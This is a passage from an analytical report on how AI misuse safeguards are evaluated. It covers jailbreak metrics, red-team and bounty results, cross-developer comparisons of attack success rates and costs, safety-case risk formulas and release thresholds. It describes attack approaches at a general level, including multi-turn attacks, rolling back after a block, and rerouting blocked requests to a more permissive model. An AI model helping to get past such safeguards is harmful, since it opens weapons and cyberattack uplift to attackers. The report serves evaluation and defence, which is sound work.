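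Police could get somewhat closer to a baseline by examining seized computers, which may show what a suspect tried before using an agent, how often those attempts failed, and whether the suspect had the skill to correct the agent's mistakes. These records would leave out everyone who was never caught. But if many of them showed people failing for months and then succeeding within days of getting an agent, they would be much stronger evidence of uplift for beginners than anything published so far.

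## Can adversaries get past the safeguards?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its hardest network tests with the models' safeguards off, but most would-be attackers can use only the public versions and need a jailbreak to get the same help. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, so experts have usually been able to get past them. Evaluations are more useful for measuring how much work a jailbreak takes and how much of the model's ability it unlocks than for showing whether one exists.

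### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

Before anyone attacks a model, its developer has to decide what the safeguards should achieve. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which dates from before February 2025, recommends five steps:

1. State the requirements. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" is a rule for users. A requirement specifies what the safeguards must prevent, and ideally which attackers the developer has in mind.
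2. Make a safeguards plan. It should cover measures that stop users from getting harmful help, measures that keep attackers from getting access at all, and measures that keep both working over time. Security against theft of the model is a separate matter.
3. Document the evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This can come from red-teaming, fixed sets of harmful requests or automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of the evidence or review it.
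4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The developer should write down its reasons, let outsiders criticise them and publish a version without the sensitive details.

The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in.

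A vague safeguard requirement weakens every later step of the evaluation. Anthropic expected the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and promised to respond quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. This is better than promising that nobody will get through, because testers can check it. But Anthropic did not specify whether failure meant a single harmful answer, a completed attack or a universal jailbreak, and the results differ depending on which definition testers use.

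### What to measure

The simplest measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. If someone tries 100 jailbreaks on one harmful request and one of them works, the success rate is 1% if each jailbreak counts as an attempt, but 100% if all the jailbreaks on a request count as one attempt.

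Two studies from 2026 measured safeguard bypass in different ways. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a study for the technology company Cisco, measured the share of attacks that succeeded. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the non-profit FAR.AI, counted how many harmful requests each jailbreak unlocked. The FAR.AI study classed a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

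Another measure is the time experts need to find their first universal jailbreak. Xander Davies, whose team at AISI does this kind of testing, calls it "a pretty rough metric" in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. The time depends on who the experts are, what they already know, and luck. Suppose a team has the same chance of success in every hour and needs seven hours on average. It will finish within two hours about a quarter of the time and need more than 14 hours about one time in seven. A single measurement of seven hours is therefore compatible with a wide range of true averages.

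Cost is easier to compare between models. If trying one attack costs c dollars and a share s of attacks are universal, an attacker can expect to spend roughly

c / s

In a made-up example where each attack costs $4 and one in 16 is universal, finding a universal attack costs $64 on average. Timm and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation that corrects for near-duplicate attacks. Their estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit for generating and testing attacks, and someone without it would have to build one.

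None of these measures shows whether the answers are accurate or useful. A model can comply with a request and still get the science wrong. The UK AI Security Institute found that the answers it got with its universal jailbreaks were about as accurate as those a similar model would give without safeguards. It also warns that a high compliance rate doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

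Timm and colleagues had three automated graders check whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half the items on a list of expected harmful content. The list came from the answers of another jailbroken model. To check the graders, FAR.AI team members who were not specialists in weapons or biology labelled 600 responses by hand. Answers had to be specific enough for an expert to assess, but no expert assessed them. "Success" in this study therefore means a detailed, relevant answer that may be wrong.

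The graders seldom marked a failed attack as successful (2.3% of the time), but they missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold, and would usually not count as universal. The misses may be concentrated among borderline answers, which would make the problem smaller. Still, FAR.AI's counts probably understate the models' weaknesses, especially in biology.

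### Harder to break, but still breakable

The best-known evidence that safeguards are improving comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tried to get two models, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, to answer requests about biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public. The later model took experts more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute thinks a novice would have taken far longer.

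Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and biological misuse is one of the areas that companies defend best. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests but only about 10 minutes to jailbreak it for other harmful requests. This gap between domains was almost as large as the improvement over time. He also found large gaps between developers, with one company's latest model taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and another's about five hours.

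There is only weak evidence that models become harder to fool as they become more intelligent. In data from a public competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. Davies attributes most of the progress to companies' investment in classifiers and specialised training. If he is right, a more capable model will not be safer unless its developer invests in better defences. These defences also do little for open-weight models.

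In April 2026, AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had identified for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

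The similarity between these six hours and the seven hours of 2025 does not show that progress stopped. One test concerned cyberattacks and the other biology. Davies also says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers have strengthened their defences. If testers and defences improve at the same rate, the number of hours stays the same, even though an attacker with last year's skills would find the new model much harder to break.

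### The tests of Claude Fable 5

The most detailed public results are for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Its cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, checks everything users send and passes suspicious conversations to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic gave most testers a set of offensive tasks that its older models could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed at one, it was probably because of the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

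| Test | Model attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | Single harmful answers within a few hours; after about two more days, sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable long tasks |
| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak |
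| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One exploit of a flaw in the Firefox browser and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| Unnamed partner, 30 public jailbreaks | Fable 5 | No harmful single requests answered |

Two more companies, 10a Labs and ALICE, completed none of the tasks they attempted.

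The choice of jailbreaks can explain why AISI got harmful answers within hours while the unnamed partner got none. AISI's testers developed their own, and the partner used ones that were already public. Developers can train their classifiers on public jailbreaks, so a test that uses them mostly shows whether developers have done so.

AISI's success with single answers is also consistent with its failure on long tasks. If a jailbreak gets each step past the safeguards 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it would complete a 30-step attack without a block only about 4% of the time (0.9^30). The safeguards can also recognise a pattern that isn't visible in any single request. 10a Labs noticed that the classifiers responded to an operation as a whole once enough of its parts had appeared.

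However, the block may come late. When Anthropic tested exploit writing with Fable 5's safeguards on and nobody trying to evade them, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. A block at that point would stop an attacker who needs the whole exploit, but one who needs help with a single difficult part might already have it.

The success rates for the bounty and the automated attacker also measure different things. The bounty had two successes in 100,000 attempts, a rate of 0.002% per attempt, whereas the automated attacker succeeded on 5% of tasks, with up to 400 turns for each. Anthropic estimates that the public attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours in total, or about 36 seconds each, so many of them must have been quick tries. The public found one task-specific jailbreak for about every 500 hours of work, which is probably a more informative figure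 than the rate per attempt.

The automated attacker also had better tools than the bounty's participants. After a block, it could return to an earlier point in the conversation, which the participants could not do. They had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not automate their attacks on a large scale. A serious criminal group might find ways around both limits.

Finally, the largest test was a public one on Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same second-stage classifier as Fable 5 but its own probe. The two probes were trained on the same data, and Anthropic believes the defences are similar, but nobody knows whether a jailbreak that failed on one model would also fail on the other. The private bounty on Fable 5 itself had only a fiftieth as many attempts.

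Whether the safeguards lasted "several days" therefore depends on what counts as failure. They failed on the first day if one harmful answer counts, but if only a universal jailbreak for complete attacks counts, they held through about two days of AISI's work and roughly five days of Trajectory Labs' attempt to apply one advanced technique. AISI was still improving its attack when Anthropic released the model. It also cautioned against comparing the hours with those for other models, because it had spent much of its time adapting its methods to long tasks.

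These tests also show little about how much harm the safeguards prevent. With its ordinary safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% of the automated attacker's tasks, and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. Anyone who wanted help with those tasks could have used an older model. Fable 5's safeguards matter mainly for attacks that the older models can't carry out, and a test of easier tasks is only indirect evidence of whether the safeguards would stop those attacks.

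### What 2,000 failures can show

The private bounty invites a simple calculation. If every submission has the same chance p of success, and the submissions are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with 2,000 failures, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^2000 = 0.05

If all 2,000 attempts fail, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3/2000, or 0.15%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n failures and no successes is about 3/n.

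Even a success rate of 0.15% per submission, the upper limit, would give someone who made 1,000 attempts a 78% chance of at least one success. The true rate could be far lower, but the bounty results can't show that it is.

A more serious problem is that the rule assumes submissions are independent, which they are not if participants keep trying variations of the same idea. If the 2,000 submissions contained only 40 different ideas, the rule's upper bound on the success rate of new ideas would be 3/40, or 7.5%.

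The chance of success also changes as attackers learn. In an invented example, a person's first attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the second has 2 in 100,000, and so on. The table compares two ways of making 2,000 attempts.

| Who makes the attempts | Expected successes | Chance that all 2,000 fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, 20 attempts each | 0.21 | 81% |
| One person, 2,000 attempts | 20 | Almost zero |

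A bounty with 100 casual participants would most likely end without a success, and the organisers would use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit of 0.15% on the chance of success per attempt. A persistent attacker's chance would exceed that limit at the 151st attempt, and the attacker would have a 71% chance of at least one success by the 500th. The limit applies to the people who took part, at the stage of learning they had reached, so it can't be extended to someone who keeps going.

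The calculation is also no longer valid once anyone succeeds. A universal jailbreak is reusable, so if its inventor publishes it, the next person's chance of success may rise from near zero to near certainty until the developer responds.

Organisers could make such results more informative by publishing how many people took part, how many hours each spent, and whether the more experienced participants got further. They could also pay people to keep trying. Anthropic in effect did this when it continued the private bounty as red-teaming paid by the hour, partly because the task was so difficult that participants might have lost interest.

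### Differences between developers

Most developers test only their own models, and each chooses its own methods. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI attacked models from four developers in the same way. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from a collection of known techniques, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The team tried these attacks on up to 360 harmful requests with the developers' own defences switched on, dropping the attacks that did badly in early rounds.

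| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert's judgement raised the share of universal jailbreaks from about 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from about 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert reused the most effective techniques in many combinations, so Grok's 385 universal jailbreaks do not imply 385 separate weaknesses. Expert and random attacks also tended to succeed in the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently.

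FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), exaggerates one result by describing the $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain. In the technical study, a jailbreak had to work in only one domain to count, and most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in just one. Safeguards can also get stronger in one domain while getting weaker in another. The expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

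The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI need equally careful interpretation. Timm and colleagues tested only chat, not agents, and left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they consider especially effective against well-defended models. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, even though AISI had broken its cyber safeguards in six hours that April. OpenAI's repairs may explain some of this difference. But FAR.AI also found none for Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks with that model. A result of "more than $14,000" therefore applies only to one unsophisticated method of attack, and an attacker who adapts might pay less.

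In a May 2026 Cisco study of 15 models, Conley and Chang compared single-message attacks with attacks that continued over a conversation. The table gives the success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
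| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Conley and Chang conclude that single-message tests are a poor predictor of how well a model resists a persistent attacker. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro support this. However, attacks on Nova 2 Lite succeeded less often in conversations than with single messages, which is odd because an attacker could always stop after one message, so persistence by itself should never lower the success rate. The two sets of attacks must differ in other ways, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone.

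Switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of adversarial conversations in the same tests. A score for "Grok" therefore means little without the settings used, and a company that builds a product on the model could weaken its safeguards without realising it by turning reasoning off.

Cisco's numbers cover requests for a broad mix of content, so they don't measure how often people can get help with weapons. Hate speech and profanity were among the types that most often got through in single messages. Cisco's researchers also chose many of the prompts because they were likely to succeed. They tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add, and used labels from Cisco's own evaluation process to decide what counted as a success.

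Press coverage has blurred this. In July, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers had got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The headline added that success rates "hit 88%". That figure matches the May study's result for Grok 4.1 Fast, which is not one of those three models, on the broad mix of requests. Getting some information about biological weapons is also much easier than getting accurate help with a difficult step.

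Despite these problems, both studies found that the Grok and Gemini models were much easier to jailbreak than those from Anthropic and OpenAI. The studies used different requests, model versions and definitions of success, so a flaw in one is unlikely to explain the agreement. The size of the gap for a skilled attacker is less certain. To measure it, the same experts would have to spend equal hours on each developer's model, with specialists checking the answers. AISI's comparisons come closest to this, but AISI does not name the models.

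### After the release

A developer can fix only the jailbreaks it knows about. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, and says that even its reports get an inconsistent response. Developers listen, but they dispute how serious a problem is, set their own timetable and don't promise to fix it. Someone who intends to use a jailbreak also has a strong reason to keep it secret rather than report it for a bounty.

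Repaired safeguards need to be tested again, as the uncertainty about GPT-5.5's final safeguards shows. So do safeguards that have been changed to trigger less often, as when Anthropic's update made Fable 5 much less likely to switch models on biology questions. Such an update may remove only false alarms, or it may also let through some requests that the old version would have caught. Earlier red-teaming can't show which, because the testers attacked the old safeguards.

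Another reason to measure false alarms is that a classifier that blocked every question about biology would pass any test of robustness but be useless to biologists. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a dangerous infection that people usually catch from rodents. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 refused only about 0.01% of harmless requests when developers used it directly, but those requests covered 16 areas of policy and were not a sample of what outbreak researchers ask. The figure probably also leaves out requests that the system passed to an older model, which answered them less well. A developer could give the same version of its safeguards to red-teamers and working virologists, then publish how long the red-teamers took to get through and how often the safeguards blocked the virologists.

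## How the answers combine in a decision to release a model

The decision to release a model depends on how much the model helps people and how long its safeguards hold. It also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model, what they could do without it, and how often somebody would stop them in time.

### Results with and without safeguards

Suppose that the public versions of two models each raise an attacker's average chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. Model A has little information that would help an attacker, and would add 0.2 points even with its safeguards off. Model B would add 4 points for anyone who got unrestricted help, but only one attacker in twenty gets it. Testing the public versions would give the same result for both models, but if someone published a universal jailbreak, B would raise the average chance of success by twenty times as much as A. Testing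 with the safeguards off would reveal this difference, but it would overstate B's danger relative to A's while the safeguards still worked.

FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish results for a model both with and without its safeguards. It tried the idea on four models current in early 2025. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. It then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

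| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 belongs with GPT-4o on knowledge but with Gemini 1.5 Pro on compliance. Both columns together show that o1's safety depended on its refusals and on OpenAI keeping the weights secret, whereas a failure of Gemini's safeguards would have mattered less. FAR.AI sorted the models using arbitrary cut-offs (60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance), so this comparison demonstrates the method but does not rate the models.

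### From red-teaming to an estimate of risk

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways to justify a release. While a model is weak, the developer can argue that it couldn't help an attacker enough to matter. Once the model could help that much, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk tolerable. A structured argument of this kind, with evidence for each claim, is called a safety case. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions making society better able to withstand misuse as another option, for example by hardening critical infrastructure.

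Several AISI researchers helped to write out the argument from safeguards in full. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm by one particular route. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the extra harm it should expect each year stays below a threshold, and goes about it like this:

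1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid red-teamers try to get answers from the safeguarded model. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots the requests fulfilled against the time spent.
3. The developer adds the cost of account bans. Real bans would keep interrupting the red-teamers, so the system only tells them when it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time for each ban.
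4. Experts estimate how many serious attempts novices make in a year, how long they persist, how much harm a success would do, and how the chance of success grows with time. They estimate this growth both without the model and with an unrestricted version.
5. The developer uses the red-team results to work out how much the safeguards slow attackers down, and so how much lower their chance of success is in the time they are willing to spend.
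6. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model, and compares the remainder with the threshold.

In symbols, the yearly risk is

a × D × (average of p(t) over all attackers)

where a is the number of attempts, D the harm from one success, and p(t) the chance of success for someone who spends time t. If a set of requests takes time w with an unrestricted model, and getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra time E, then

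p_safeguarded(w + E) = p_unrestricted(w)

In an invented example, an attacker who will give up after ten weeks has a 2% chance of success without a model and a 6% chance with an unrestricted one. If evading the safeguards takes four of those weeks, the attacker gets only six weeks of useful help, which might give them a 3% chance. The safeguards would then cut the uplift from 4 percentage points to 1. If evasion took nine weeks, the attacker would probably do better without the model.

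In 2025, AISI's experts needed seven hours for a biology jailbreak, which would hardly slow down someone prepared to spend ten weeks. Safeguards help much more if novices take far longer than experts, or if the developer repairs jailbreaks so quickly that attackers have to keep finding new ones.

The imagined developer therefore keeps red-teaming after release and buys jailbreaks on the black market. If its risk estimate is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak to test whether a month was short enough. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to use the model's help. They leave faster attacks as an open problem, which is a big one for cybersecurity, where GPT-6.2 Astra typically got through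 AISI's hardest network in less than a day.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, and suggest choosing the inputs cautiously to compensate. They assume, for instance, that the number of attempts is fixed, although people who would never have tried might do so if a model were easily available. They also assume that the model affects an attempt only through the time it takes, but Active Site's novices often used the wrong pieces of DNA, which is a different problem. The case covers only novices, so it doesn't address the risk from a state laboratory. The estimate probably deserves little trust, but critics can dispute specific inputs if the developer has written them down.

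### Which input moves the answer most

A simpler formula shows how the inputs interact. The expected number of extra successful attacks per year is

N × b × u × (1 − c)

where N is the number of attempts, b the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, u the chance of success that unrestricted help adds, and c the share of would-be successes that somebody catches in time. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, 5% get past the safeguards, the help adds 4 percentage points, and the authorities or the developer catch half. The result is 100 × 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.1, or one extra success every ten years. With no safeguards it would be two a year.

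Doubling N, b or u doubles the answer, so the input that matters most is the one whose true value could be furthest from its estimate. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low and high values | Extra successes per year | High result divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 30 to 300 | 0.03 to 0.3 | 10 |
| Share past the safeguards | 0.5% to 100% | 0.01 to 2 | 200 |
| Added chance of success | 1 to 10 points | 0.025 to 0.25 | 10 |
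| Share caught in time | 80% to 20% | 0.04 to 0.16 | 4 |

These ranges are also invented, and a wider range for the number of attempts would be easy to defend, because Olvera's two specialists differed a hundredfold on how many people have the means. The share that gets past the safeguards is unusual because it can change overnight. If a universal jailbreak were public for one month of the year and gave every attacker full access during that month, the average share would rise from 5% to about 13%, and the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.26. These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because an attempt that lasts for months would get only part of its help during that month.

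Averages can also hide most of the risk. Suppose that 90 of the 100 attackers are novices, of whom 1% get past the safeguards and gain 2 points. The other ten are skilled, and 41% get past the safeguards and gain 22 points. The averages are still 5% and 4 points, but the expected number of successes is now 0.46 a year instead of 0.1, and the ten skilled attackers account for nearly all of it. A developer that multiplies averages will underestimate the risk whenever the people best at evading safeguards also gain the most from the model's help.

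Safeguards can fail without an attacker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than the general public. But Clymer and colleagues' whole argument depends on the claim that safeguards will stay in place, and red-teaming would not have revealed that they were off elsewhere.

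### One model, two releases

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows how a company reasons when it can't put numbers on most of these inputs. The easier question was whether the model could give people with basic training significant help with known weapons (CB-1). Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident either way, but treated the model as having this capability by default because it had done the same with weaker models.

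CB-2, the replacement of scarce experts in making novel weapons, was much harder to judge. The tabletop exercise in which generalists beat specialists suggested that the model had this capability, and so did two other results. The model made good predictions about unpublished biological sequences even when its training material was misleading, whereas earlier models had been misled. Several red-teamers also said that it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

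Anthropic weighed this against the model's lack of new ideas and its poor strategic judgement. The model sometimes noticed a flaw in a user's plan but carried out the plan anyway, and it underestimated how errors add up over a long project. Anthropic also expected the model to do worse in ordinary laboratories than in tests, as it had seen in software engineering. It concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

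The wording of the threshold mattered here. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to cover helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model meets the threshold only if it could substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, which sounds much closer to the old wording than the new.

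Anthropic added protection without waiting for the model to reach the threshold. It released the same weights in two forms. The public version, Fable 5, had new classifiers that covered even ordinary research biology. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, with a programme for biologists planned for later. With vetting, the formula depends on who can pass as a trustworthy user instead of who can jailbreak the model.

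This arrangement made the model less useful to the public. At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Even after the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design went to a weaker model, so professional biologists needed the vetted route. That trade-off seems reasonable if vetting is quick, but poor for a small laboratory that can't get approved.

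Neither form of release deals with theft. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state team that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, perhaps by stealing the weights. It rated the overall risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any earlier model.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that this case shows companies now make real decisions in the grey area below their thresholds. It proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, defined by how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. Outsiders would then at least know in advance what triggers the extra safeguards. At present, the trigger seems to be Anthropic's sense of how close the model has come to the next threshold.

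### The outside review of Mythos 5.1

In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and kept the same biological safeguards. A new tabletop exercise slightly weakened the case for CB-2. This time the specialist teams scored marginally higher than the generalists, although graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart. Red-teamers also found that the model wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits they had given it, such as a small space or staff.

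Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2. However, they had three objections to how Anthropic got there:

- The expert panels were very small. Only three people rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two of them thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 out of 4. With a panel this small, replacing one person could change the picture completely.
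- One automated test may have understated the model's ability. In the RNA task, where it beat most of the human specialists, the model had a budget worth about $50, and the reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times as many resources. A bigger budget might have put it ahead of all of them.
- Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its chemical and biological findings before release, although it had given outside testers a version of the model for other risks.

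The lack of an independent check seems the most serious weakness. More experts and bigger budgets would improve the evidence, but readers would still have to trust the interpretation of a company that wants to sell the model. An outsider with access to the confidential results could confirm or dispute the conclusion in a few weeks, and SecureBio has already done something similar for one of Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of these reports but had not done so for the August one.

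### Thresholds at other companies and in the EU

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels that resemble Anthropic's. A model is "High" if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. A model is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the work without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

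Despite their similarity, the two thresholds differ in two ways. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, so the baseline doesn't rise as newer models come into common use. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold also depends on whether an expert could succeed with the model, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 depends on whether the model could replace a world-leading expert. A model that made good experts much better but couldn't replace the best ones might therefore be "Critical" for OpenAI and below CB-2 for Anthropic.

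The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold at uplift that lets actors with low to medium resources cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is closer to Clymer and colleagues' calculation, because expected harm depends on the number of attackers and the damage they do as well as on the model's ability. It is also harder to test, because no laboratory trial measures the number of attackers or the damage they do.

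Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI define their own tiers of risk, decide what risk they will accept, and have to justify their decisions to the regulator. The code itself doesn't set a level of uplift. It can therefore hold a company to its own standard, but two signatories could release equally dangerous models under different standards. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the code and for California's law on frontier models, with tiers that correspond to CB-1 and CB-2.

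### When users can remove the safeguards

Clymer and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their safety case, and the formula shows why. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so b is close to 100%. The developer can't see how people use it, so c falls, though police and companies that screen DNA orders may still catch someone. In the invented example, if b rises to about 100% and c drops from 50% to 20%, the expected number of extra successes rises from 0.1 to 3.2 a year.

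To bring it back to 0.1, the developer would have to show that the model adds no more than 0.125 points to an attacker's chance of success. A trial that could detect a rise from 2% to 2.125% would need about 200,000 people in each group. So an uplift trial can show that an open-weight model is too dangerous to release, but it can't show that the model is safe by this standard. The developer has to argue instead that the model fails at some step every attacker needs, that people can already download something equally good, or that society's defences are strong enough.

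The one-month rule has no equivalent for open-weight models either, since nobody can recall the copies. The weights may also become more useful over time, as people write better software for running them as agents. A developer of an open-weight model should therefore estimate what users will be able to do with it in two or three years, whereas a company with a closed model can look a few months ahead and revise its decision later.

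### What five cases of real use add

No trial can measure how many people would attempt an attack or what they would do after a refusal, but monitoring of real use offers some evidence on both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the five cases, mentioned earlier, of research that could support biological weapons. All the users were working scientists, and none used a Fable or Mythos model.

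One platform resold Claude access to researchers in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. It sent Claude a grant application for work on making a virus more transmissible, and the classifier blocked the request. The platform's developer then built a system that passed such requests to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

This suggests a correction to the formula. If an attacker takes a refused request to another company, the first company's safeguards remove only the difference in uplift between its model and the best model that will answer. For example, if the refusing model would have added 4 points and the best alternative adds 3, a perfect safeguard prevents 1 point of uplift.

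Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting a dangerous virus to mammals. Because the classifiers protected the stronger models, the researcher used two of the weakest, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Here the safeguards apparently did reduce the uplift, although Anthropic couldn't compare the researcher's progress with and without Claude.

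In the other three cases the classifiers blocked little or nothing. In about an hour, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on how certain viruses evade the immune system. Two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims, and one of them told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were neither novices nor working on known weapons. Because of cases like these, the company now wants evidence of who its users are.

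The cases are better evidence about who wants access than about who wants to do harm. Anthropic does not claim that any of the five intended harm. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. Scientists might hide their location because they want the best tools. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

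Monitoring also misses a great deal. The reselling platform used a service that keeps no record of conversations. Five cases in eight or nine months are therefore a minimum for one company, and can't be used as N. They may be most useful for correcting the trials, because most uplift studies have tested novices with a cooperative model, while the users who worried Anthropic most were professionals with laboratories, grants and access to a second model.

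### What developers should publish

Outsiders can check a release decision only if they know how the company reached it. STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, lists what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has six parts:

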